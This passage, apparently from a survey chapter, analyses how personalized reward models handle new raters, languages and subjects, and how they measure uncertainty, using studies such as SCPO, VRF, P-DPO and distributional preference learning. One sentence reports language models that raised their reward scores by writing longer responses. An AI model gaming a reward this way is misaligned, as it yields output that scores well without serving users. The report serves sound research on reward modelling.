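If a group is rare in the training data but not absent, developers can give its comparisons more weight. The usual weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training data. In the example of the two age groups, the weights are 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for raters under 40 and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for older ones. The weighted share of comparisons that favour A is then 40%, matching the share in the target population.

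Weighting the comparisons to match the target population reduces the effective sample size. A standard formula for this size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each comparison. If older raters make up 80% of the target population but made only 100 of 1,000 comparisons, the weighted data are about as informative as 155 comparisons from the right population, and a few careless older raters could distort the result. If the training data contain no older raters, the weight is 0.8 / 0 and the method fails.

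The reweighted model is also still pooled. It now predicts B for everyone, which is right for 60% of the new population but only 20% of raters under 40. A developer who wants to serve both groups well needs separate models or a personalized one.

Oh and colleagues use weights differently. Their method, SCPO, starts with a general reward model and some comparisons from one country. It discards many of the comparisons that the general model already predicts correctly, since these teach it little about the country. When the general model disagrees with the rater, the comparison gets the weight

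exp([r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)] / β)

where r is the general model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison in which the general model scores the rater's choice 1 point lower has a weight of 0.37. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is 0.05. The reasoning is that a small disagreement is probably a real cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake. But a large disagreement could also be the most distinctive preference a group has, and SCPO would largely ignore it.

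With tuned settings, SCPO raised the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy to 63.4%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With Tülu 3, the best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering without the weights reduced accuracy to 46.9% and 39.1%. A model trained only on the cases that the general model got wrong apparently learns to reverse the general model's judgments, including the many correct ones.

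### Synthetic raters

A developer with no data from a group could ask a language model to answer as its members would. Xu and colleagues gave four language models demographic personas and asked them to rate texts as those people would. The table shows the average error, in points, for the best of the four, Llama 3.3 70B, and for a rule that always guesses the average rating. Safety ratings use a three-point scale, and the others use a five-point scale.

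| Task | Average rating | Llama with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 |

Llama beat the average on three tasks and lost to it on two. The other three models lost to it in 14 of 15 tests. The comparison did not include a language model without a persona, so even Llama's successes may come from understanding the text rather than imitating a group.

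Adding synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's real training data improved its predictions of offensiveness and safety. It helped little with politeness and not at all with judgments of how doctors talk to patients, which depend heavily on personal experience. Randomly chosen personas helped more than ones selected to represent different clusters of raters, so the benefit may have come from having more data rather than from representing more groups.

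Xu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to synthetic ratings from rare groups and from personas that had matched human ratings well. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires human ratings from similar people, and a missing group has none. They warn that synthetic ratings can reduce people to stereotypes, and recommend never using these ratings in place of real and diverse human judgments.

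*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) combines simulated respondents to reproduce a population's survey answers. For Hong Kong, respondents generated for a different population gave a lower average error than respondents generated for Hong Kong, apparently because they were more varied. Local respondents helped on the unusual questions where Hong Kong's answers were distinctive. A new population most needs its own data on such questions, and a low average error can hide poor predictions on them.

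### Adding new people to a jury over time

Future raters are also missing from the training data. As people's values change, a model trained on today's raters will gradually represent its users' values less accurately. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes updating the raters without retraining the whole reward model.

The proposal reuses LoRe's basis rewards, which a developer learns once from a large dataset. For each decision, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personalized reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To add new people to the pool of possible jurors later, the developer collects a small set of comparisons from them and fits only their weights. The weights can be negative, as in PReF.

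In one version, the jury contains everyone recruited in the last ω rounds. Freedman measures the distance between the jury's tastes and the current population's, using only the direction of each person's weights because their overall size does not affect a ranking. On this scale, two people with exactly opposite weights are 2 apart. If the population moves by at most δ in each round, the distance is at most

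estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The first term comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, the second from having a limited number of jurors, and the third from keeping jurors from earlier rounds. If δ is 0.02, drawing a jury from the last 11 rounds can add an error of up to 0.1. A jury from the latest round alone avoids this error, but it has fewer members and represents the population less reliably.

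Freedman demonstrated the method with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral values such as equality and respect for authority. After 20 comparisons from each rater, the fitted models ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. A jury drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of three questions. The developer's choice of voting rule therefore matters more when the jurors are more varied.

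The simulation does not test the hardest part of a population change, which is that new people may care about something new. The model's basis rewards are the six moral values, and the simulated raters care about nothing else. The bound has the same gap, because it compares only the parts of people's tastes that the basis rewards can express. The jury can therefore appear up to date while misjudging what a later generation wants. A developer could check for this by holding back some of each new juror's comparisons when fitting that juror's weights. If the fitted weights predict the held-back comparisons much less accurately than they did for earlier jurors, the basis rewards probably need retraining.

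## Unfamiliar questions, languages and response styles

Even when the raters are familiar, the text a reward model scores may differ from its training data. Prompts may be harder or cover a new subject, such as medicine instead of everyday chat. The responses may come from a language model that tends to write at a different length or use a different layout. The text may also be in a different language, such as French instead of English. A developer who enters a new market may face all these changes at once, but tests that change one at a time show which of them harms the reward model's performance most.

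### Shortcuts that stop working

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers in 70% of the training comparisons, because longer answers usually contain more of what they asked for. A reward model that scores answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, is then 70% accurate. Later the same raters start asking for one-line computer commands, and they choose the shorter answer 60% of the time. The model's accuracy falls to 40%, worse than guessing, even though the raters still want useful answers.

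Words can mislead a model in the same way. If preferred medical answers in the training data often include "talk to your doctor", the model may learn to reward the phrase itself. It will then overrate a bad answer that contains the phrase and underrate a good one that gives the same advice in other words or another language.

Response styles differ between language models too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), compares Llama models, which tend to write a few structured steps, with Qwen models, which write longer solutions. A reward model trained on one style may misjudge the other. Reinforcement learning can also create a new style during training. The survey cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which language models learned to raise their scores by writing longer responses, so the reward model was then scoring text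 that its own mistakes had reinforced.

### An early test of prompts and responses

Liu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 72.3% for a reward model on familiar prompts and responses, a figure from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023). LeVine and colleagues tested a small OpenAssistant reward model on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, which were part of the model's training data. To create unfamiliar text, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

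They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. For example, a model might make 60 predictions with 90% confidence and get 75% of them right, then make 40 with 60% confidence and get 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 0% = 9%.

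| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the posts reduced it by only 2. One likely reason is that both summaries in a comparison share a post, so anything the translated post adds to both scores cancels out. Another possible reason is that the model made little use of the post. In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than they expected. A model that hardly uses the post cannot reliably distinguish an accurate summary from a fluent but inaccurate one.

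The random changes also affected the model's confidence. When the summaries were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they were badly garbled, confidence fell as well, and the model was better calibrated than on clean English. Even a model that guesses can be perfectly calibrated, though, if it reports 50% confidence. Translating the summaries had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words, a level at which the model was overconfident.

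The 65.7% figure comes from the translated summaries, not from random word changes as the survey states. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random changes represent any real shift, and they note that the original preference may not hold once a summary is mostly nonsense. Translation has a milder version of this problem, since a bad translation can remove the difference that made one summary better. The study tested one small model on one dataset, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much accuracy a current model would lose.

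### Explicit and implicit reward models

A more recent study, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asks whether the way a model computes its score affects how it handles new wording. Most reward models are explicit, meaning that they have a final layer that outputs a score. But any language model trained on comparisons also defines an implicit reward:

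r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained language model would write response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. If training doubles the probability of a response, its reward is 0.69β, however likely the response was to begin with. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons, uses this formula and so needs no separate reward model. The two kinds of reward model can have the same starting model, data and loss.

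Razin and colleagues show why an implicit reward model can fail on new words by considering one-word responses. Suppose the training data teach that "yes" is better than "no", and the test compares "certainly" with "nope". The language model's final layer has a row of numbers U_y for each word y. It multiplies this row by h_x, its internal representation of the prompt, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. The implicit reward is then

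r(x, y) = β [(U_y − U_y⁰) · h_x − log(Z / Z⁰)]

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the superscript marks values before training. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and training changes the rows for "yes" and "no" but no others. For "certainly" and "nope", the first term stays at zero. The second term is the same for both words, so they always receive equal rewards, and the model can only guess which is better, however long it trains.

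An explicit reward model can do better because its score is u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) represents the prompt and response together and u is the final layer. One training step changes the score of a new response by a positive constant c times

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

Suppose the language model represents "yes" as (1, 0), "no" as (−1, 0), "certainly" as (0.8, 0.3) and "nope" as (−0.7, 0.2). The difference between "yes" and "no" is (2, 0), so learning that "yes" is better than "no" raises the score of "certainly" by 1.6c and lowers that of "nope" by 1.4c. The preference generalizes because the language model already represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. It would not generalize to a French word that the model represented far from its English equivalent.

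The proof assumes one-word responses and representations that don't change during training. Razin and colleagues dropped the second assumption and tested the idea on short responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. They trained models to prefer agreement, using four phrasings of each position. On those phrasings, the explicit and implicit models were always right. On new phrasings such as "absolutely" and "not really", the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

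Accuracy that far below 50% means that the implicit models had learned to rank the wrong answer higher. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could take its place, so training a model to write "yes" can make "absolutely" less likely. But the experiment used only two new phrasings for each position, so the problem should be much smaller in ordinary text.

### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

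For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the dataset graded by GPT-4. They used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and trained each three times. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, leaving the prompts in English. The researchers also trained a judge model that answers whether a response is good without reasoning first. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes".

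| Test | Explicit | Implicit | Yes-or-no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |

Paraphrasing reduced the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points, although the researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. So explicit models evidently depend on wording too. Translation reduced their accuracy by 9 to 11 points, more than in the older experiment with Reddit summaries.

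Implicit models were less accurate than explicit models on every version of the UltraFeedback test, but most of the gap was already present on the original version. Implicit models lost about as much accuracy as explicit models when the wording changed, and only about 3 points in translation. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. They attribute the initial gap to the same weakness, since ordinary test responses also use words in new ways. That may be right, but the losses alone do not show that implicit models are more sensitive to paraphrase or translation.

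When the subject changed, the implicit models matched or far outperformed the explicit ones, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. A new subject did not always reduce accuracy. Explicit models trained on general chat were as accurate on code as on chat, but close to chance on one of the mathematics tests.

The failure was clearer when the models were trained on mathematics. After 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, the explicit models scored 97.1% on new RewardMATH examples and 98.8% on the other mathematics test. On UltraFeedback they scored 48.7%, no better than chance at predicting which chat response was better. The implicit models scored 97.2% on RewardMATH but only 51.5% on the other mathematics test, which suggests that they had learned the wording of RewardMATH.

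Each test has only 200 examples, so a difference of a point or two between French and Spanish means little. The translated tests reuse GPT-4's preference labels for the English text, so they measure whether a reward model can recognize the same answer in another language, not whether it can predict what French or Spanish speakers would choose.

General-purpose reward models may be less sensitive to wording than models trained on 2,000 comparisons. Ma and colleagues paraphrased every response in Personalized RewardBench and tested six ready-made reward models on the paraphrases. No model's average accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points. This is encouraging, but a paraphrase is a much smaller change than a new language or subject.

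### Step-level reward models outside mathematics

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer. Developers often train these models on mathematics because a computer can check many of the final answers. A model trained this way might learn to recognize sound reasoning in general, or only what good mathematics looks like.

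Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which a step-level reward model trained on mathematics also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. This makes sense, since a step in a physics solution often follows from the previous one by algebra, while a step in a historical argument may be logical and still rest on a false claim about what happened.

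Zeng and colleagues got better results across subjects by adding synthetic training data from areas such as law, philosophy and biology. But Liu and colleagues point out that such remedies mostly help with changes that developers anticipated when they built the data. The cold-start problem remains for subjects that nobody thought to include.

Harder questions within the same subject also cause errors. Step-level models trained on school and competition mathematics become less accurate on problems from the AIME, a more difficult US competition. In another study that the survey describes, Sun and colleagues trained step-level models on easier problems and used the scores to weight votes among many candidate answers to harder ones. This improved results by 8% to 10% over a simple majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4%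 for ordinary training on example solutions from the full dataset. A reward model that is too unreliable to judge a single answer may therefore still help when a system combines many scores.

These experiments measure correctness, which does not depend on the rater. The errors still matter for personalization, because fitting a new rater's weights does not correct them.

### Do judges that reason transfer better?

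An ordinary reward model computes its score in a single pass, so it does the same amount of computation per word however hard the question is. A judge model that writes out its reasoning can check claims one by one before it decides. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about value models, which estimate whether an unfinished solution will succeed. In its experiments, single-pass models made similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while models that reasoned first improved with size and did better on unfamiliar data. Predicting a rater's preference is a different task, but the same limit on computation applies.

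Liu and colleagues collect nine direct comparisons from experiments led by Lunjun Zhang and by Khalifa. In each one, a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, and a reasoning judge built on the same language model guided the choice of answers to a set of problems. The figures are the share of problems that the system then answered correctly, and some are readings from graphs. These are six of the nine:

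| Experiment and problems | Familiar to the judge | Scalar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: school mathematics | Yes | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Zhang: competition mathematics | No | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Zhang: general knowledge | No | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Khalifa: competition mathematics | Yes | 80% | 87% |
| Khalifa: physics | No | 64% | 73% |
| Khalifa: programming | No | 62% | 66% |

The reasoning judge did better in all nine comparisons. Its average lead was 4.7 points on the five familiar kinds of problem and 5.4 points on the four unfamiliar ones. Reasoning helped hardly more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, so the comparisons don't show that it is especially good at transferring to new subjects. They do support using a reasoning judge where the extra computation is acceptable.

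Some of the benefit may not come from reasoning. The yes-or-no judge that Razin and colleagues trained wrote no reasoning, but translation reduced its accuracy by only 4 to 5 points, about half the drop for explicit models. The judge kept the language model's original output layer instead of learning a new one, which may have preserved more of what the model knew about other languages.

Reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the judge does not know. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested judges on long answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, scientific research and medicine. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with the source document and one without it, and the researchers counted the answer written with the document as better. They also trained their own judge, OpenReward, to look up evidence with external tools before deciding.

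| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, scalar | 45.2% | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| RM-R1, reasons first | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| RM-R1 after training on similar pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

On science and medicine, the scalar model and the judges that reasoned without tools both scored close to chance. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know more of the material. Errors in the labels may also explain part of the result. Another judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 33% on medicine, so it usually preferred the answer written without the document. Either those answers were misleadingly fluent or some of them were better.

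OpenReward's large lead over RRM, a reasoning judge of similar size, does not carry over to other tests. It was 37 points ahead on Hu and colleagues' own data, but its average lead was 0.4 points on two established benchmarks made by other researchers. Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward on more than 27,000 pairs made in the same way as their test pairs, so it may have learned to recognize answers based on a document.

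### When both the rater and the question are new

PRISM-X pairs an unseen topic, emotional wellbeing, with familiar people. Other studies have tested new people and new questions together.

The evidence for PLUS is mixed. It handled unfamiliar animals in Nam and colleagues' toy dataset, but the test only required it to put a new animal's name into a familiar kind of sentence. On PRISM, where new participants also wrote new prompts, it did worse than the pooled model, even though most of the topics were familiar.

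P-GenRM, which writes a scoring rubric for each question, appears to do better. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Chatbot Arena and PRISM and tested it on LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the StackExchange websites. Each question comes with the user's explanation of what they need to know, and language models extracted a list of criteria from this explanation. The reward models received three of the user's past interactions but not the criteria.

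LaMP-QA contains no pairs of answers with a known preference, so the researchers compared rankings of language models instead. Six language models answered every question. Three strong models graded the answers using the criteria, and each language model's total grade determined its rank in each subject area. Each reward model also ranked the six. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 for random orders.

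| Reward or judge model | Arts | Personal development | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |
| SynthesizeMe, 8 billion | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| P-GenRM, 8 billion | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

Zhang and colleagues take P-GenRM's lead over a much larger model as a sign of strong generalization to new users. But the lead is about as small as it could be. For six items, the rank correlation is

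1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. The sum is always an even number, so the smallest possible change is 2/35, or 0.057. P-GenRM was one such step behind Qwen3 in arts and one step ahead in each of the other two areas. The whole difference between 0.638 and 0.619 is therefore one step in one of three rankings, which exchanging two neighbouring models could produce. A random order of six models would reach 0.714, P-GenRM's best result, about 7% of the time.

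The test also provides little evidence about personalization, because a reward model could rank all six language models perfectly by knowing which ones generally write better answers, without knowing anything about the users. Qwen3's result is further complicated because it ranked a set of answers that it had written itself.

Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, comes closer to the question because only one answer in each of its pairs is meant to suit the user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers to questions from LaMP-QA. The researchers trained the personalized reward models on Chatbot Arena, then tested them on users of the sites where the LaMP-QA questions were posted. Each user contributed one question about arts, lifestyle or society. The users, the questions and the way the answers were produced were all new to the models.

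The new users had no past comparisons, so the methods had to be adapted to learn about them only from a written profile of their earlier posts. PAL, for example, normally fits its weights to a user's comparisons, but here a small network predicted the weights from the user's five most recent posts. The results below are averages over the three subject areas, with two sizes of Llama model.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
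|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The most accurate of the 20 versions was the smaller ordinary reward model without a profile. With the larger language model, profiles usually helped, but the order of the methods changed completely. Without a profile, VPL came last at 3 billion parameters and nearly first at 8 billion. A developer could not safely choose a method for new users from either column alone.

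Ma and colleagues' main comparison uses the 8B results without a profile, so VPL's lead over the ordinary reward model there is weak evidence for personalization. The paper also defines "no profile" inconsistently. Ma and colleagues write in one place that they withheld the user's profile, and in another that some of the no-profile versions still received information about the user and lacked only a written persona.

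Ready-made models that knew nothing about the users did at least as well. InternLM2-7B, a scalar reward model, averaged 70.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74.6%. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want from an answer. The way the pairs were built also contributes. Human annotators rated the intended winners 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6, although the researchers say that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. Simple classifiers that used only common function words, or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, reached 61% to 65% after training on part of the benchmark, and several of the personalized models scored no higher.

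A high benchmark score is also an uncertain guide to a reward model's usefulness. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to select responses from a small language model or to train it, then graded the responses against the users' criteria. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark accuracy, but using it led to the second-best responses in both tests. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These correlations were higher than those for PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but with only six models they are too weak to settle which benchmark is better.

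The personalized models had to infer each user's criteria. When the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the actual criteria, its accuracy on these unfamiliar questions rose to between 98% and 99%, so most of its earlier errors came from lacking that information.

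## Measuring uncertainty and falling back on the pooled model

A reward model gives every response a score, even when it has no data on the rater or the subject, and the score alone does not show how much evidence supports it. A system that also measures its uncertainty can ask another question, pass the decision to a person, or stay close to the pooled model until it learns more about the rater.

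### How far to trust a few examples

Shrinkage is a statistical method that moves an estimate from a typical value towards a person's own data as the data accumulate. Suppose the system has to estimate one rater weight, w. Among the seen raters this weight has mean w₀ and variance t². Each example from the new rater gives a noisy reading of w, with noise variance s², and the n readings average m. If the weights and the noise both follow normal distributions, the most probable w minimizes

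(w − w₀)² / t² + Σ (reading − w)² / s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − w₀) / t² = n(m − w) / s², and solving for w gives

w = w₀ + [n·t² / (n·t² + s²)] · (m − w₀)

The fraction in square brackets is how far the estimate moves from the typical weight towards the rater's own average. The remaining variance is 1 / (1/t² + n/s²). The table uses t² = 0.25, s² = 1, a typical weight of 0.5 and a rater whose readings average 0.9.

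| Examples | Fraction of the way | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If the seen raters are very similar, t² is small and the system needs more examples before it departs from the average. It also needs more if raters choose inconsistently, which makes s² large.

The formula is only approximate for reward models, because a comparison doesn't measure a weight directly. A direct measurement adds 1/s² to the precision (one divided by the variance). A comparison adds about p(1 − p)d², as in PReF's uncertainty formula, where p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice and d is the score difference. If the responses are 2 points apart and the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 1, as much as one example in the table. If the model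 gave the rater's choice a 95% probability, the comparison would add only 0.19.

The method depends on having the right w₀ and t². If a rater comes from a population missing from the training data, both values describe other people, and the system will pull its estimate of the rater's tastes towards theirs.

### A generic user for people the model does not know

P-DPO, a personalized form of direct preference optimization, has a fallback for users with no examples at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user an embedding that the language model reads before the prompt, as if it were ten extra words. In one version, user i's embedding is e_i = e₀ + o_i, where everyone shares e₀ and o_i is a personal offset. Training uses every comparison twice:

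α · (loss with e_i) + (1 − α) · (loss with e₀)

The part with e₀ does not depend on who made the comparison, so with this embedding the model learns to respond much as a model trained with ordinary DPO would. The model uses e₀ for unknown users.

To test the fallback, Li and colleagues took ten of the people who had judged the TL;DR summaries and changed their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, the shortest possible. With e₀, it produced summaries about as long as an ordinary DPO model's, so a new user who likes short summaries would get long ones.

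e₀ corresponds to w₀ in shrinkage. But P-DPO's loss has no penalty on the offsets, so it doesn't shrink the offset of a user who supplied only three comparisons. *PRISM-X* tested a related version of P-DPO on real people, but Kirk and colleagues had trained that version on those participants' earlier ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about e₀.

A pooled fallback also has a bias that more data will not remove. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Borda count reflects how many people prefer a response but not how strongly. In their example, most users of a college-application chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read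 about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families, so the pooled model learns to score that information low. A new user who needs the grant then gets advice that leaves it out.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, represents each rater by a probability distribution instead of a single list of weights. An encoder reads each of the rater's comparisons separately and outputs a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each of 64 positions. VRF then combines the comparisons by precision:

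μ_u = Σ (μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ (1 / σ_i²)

σ_u² = 1 / Σ (1 / σ_i²)

Suppose that at one position a clear comparison gives an estimate of 1.0 with variance 0.5, and an ambiguous one gives −0.2 with variance 2. Their precisions are 2 and 0.5, so the combined mean is 0.76, much closer to the clear comparison's estimate, and the combined variance is 0.4.

VRF's formula would become the shrinkage formula if it included the seen raters' average as one more term, with variance t². VRF omits that term, although its training keeps raters' distributions close to patterns learned from the whole population. Its formula therefore gives no estimate before a rater's first comparison, and after one comparison, μ_u is the estimate from that comparison alone.

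The formula also doesn't account for contradictions between comparisons. Each σ_i comes from a single comparison, so σ_u would be the same whether ten equally clear comparisons agreed or conflicted. Lee and colleagues report more uncertainty for a PRISM participant whose ten choices reflect five styles than for one whose ten choices reflect two. Under their formula, the difference must come from choices that look ambiguous individually, not from conflict among them.

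The next step turns the distribution into rater weights. Each basis reward k has its own mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k at the same 64 positions, and VRF measures the rater's distance from it:

distance² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / 64

Nearer basis rewards get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. This is a sensible way to share information between raters, but it does not guarantee that the model falls back on the pooled model when it is uncertain about a rater. If every basis reward had the same σ_k, the rater's uncertainty would add the same amount to every distance and leave the weights unchanged. Otherwise, greater uncertainty about a rater shifts weight towards basis rewards with a similarly wide spread, which helps only if those represent common tastes.

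Finally, VRF reduces its confidence when the basis rewards disagree about a comparison. Let μ_Δ be the weighted average of the score gaps on the basis rewards and σ_Δ² their weighted variance. The loss is

−log σ( μ_Δ / √(1 + πσ_Δ²/8) )

where the σ outside the brackets is the logistic function. If two equally weighted basis rewards both favour a response by 1 point, the predicted probability is 73%. If one favours it by 3 points and the other opposes it by 1, the average is still 1 but the variance is 4, and the probability falls to 65%. Comparisons like this have less influence on training.

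However, σ_Δ² measures the spread across basis rewards, not the lack of data about the rater. A rater with only one comparison therefore gets no discount if their weight falls entirely on one basis reward, while a rater whose mixed taste is well documented does get one. The discount still appears useful. On the two datasets of human preferences, replacing this loss with the ordinary one reduced accuracy on unseen raters by 1.6 and 3.5 points, and replacing precision weighting with a plain average reduced it by 0.6 and 1.0 points.

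Lee and colleagues also tested whether VRF's probabilities were better calibrated than a pooled model's. The table includes the average loss, which is 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%.

| Dataset | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, VRF | Loss, pooled | Loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.686 | 0.635 |
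| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen rater | 13.5% | 7.6% | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen rater | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.728 | 0.720 |

On PRISM, the calibration error fell by 68%. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons, it rose slightly, but by much less than the results varied between runs. Both models were still badly overconfident in that setting. They usually picked the right response, but would have had a lower loss if they had predicted 50% every time.

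These figures combine seen and unseen raters, so they do not show how well calibrated VRF is for new raters. The comparison also omits a much simpler remedy, dividing all the pooled model's score gaps by one constant chosen on held-out data. That would also reduce overconfidence and might achieve some of the same improvement.

### Why a prediction is uncertain

A prediction near 50% can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

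| Cause | What would reduce the uncertainty | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparisons from this rater | More comparisons from the same person | Stay near the pooled score, or ask the rater |
| An unfamiliar subject | Comparisons or expertise on the subject | Consult an expert or a stronger judge |
| Raters disagree with one another | Knowing this rater's taste | Personalize |
| The rater chooses inconsistently | Very little | Accept a probability near 50% |

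Researchers need repeated judgments to separate a rater's inconsistency from differences between raters. Asking one person the same question twice measures the first, and asking several people measures the second. PRISM has only one rater for each answer, so researchers cannot use it to separate the two directly.

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates how much judgments of a response vary. In its simpler version, each response has a mean score μ and a variance v, and the probability that A beats B is

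Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, A wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 4.5, it wins 63% of the time. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others reward avoiding harm, without telling the model which was which. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harm data, but 53% with the two combined, so the method had detected that information was missing.

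A system can also use the variance to be more cautious. When the researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution instead of by the mean, the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 32%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, so the method was an improvement only when it used the low score.

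High variance suggests that people disagree about this sort of response, so asking a new rater about it might be worthwhile. It does not show which side the rater is on. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their method does not measure uncertainty from limited data, so it may give a low variance on a subject absent from its training data.

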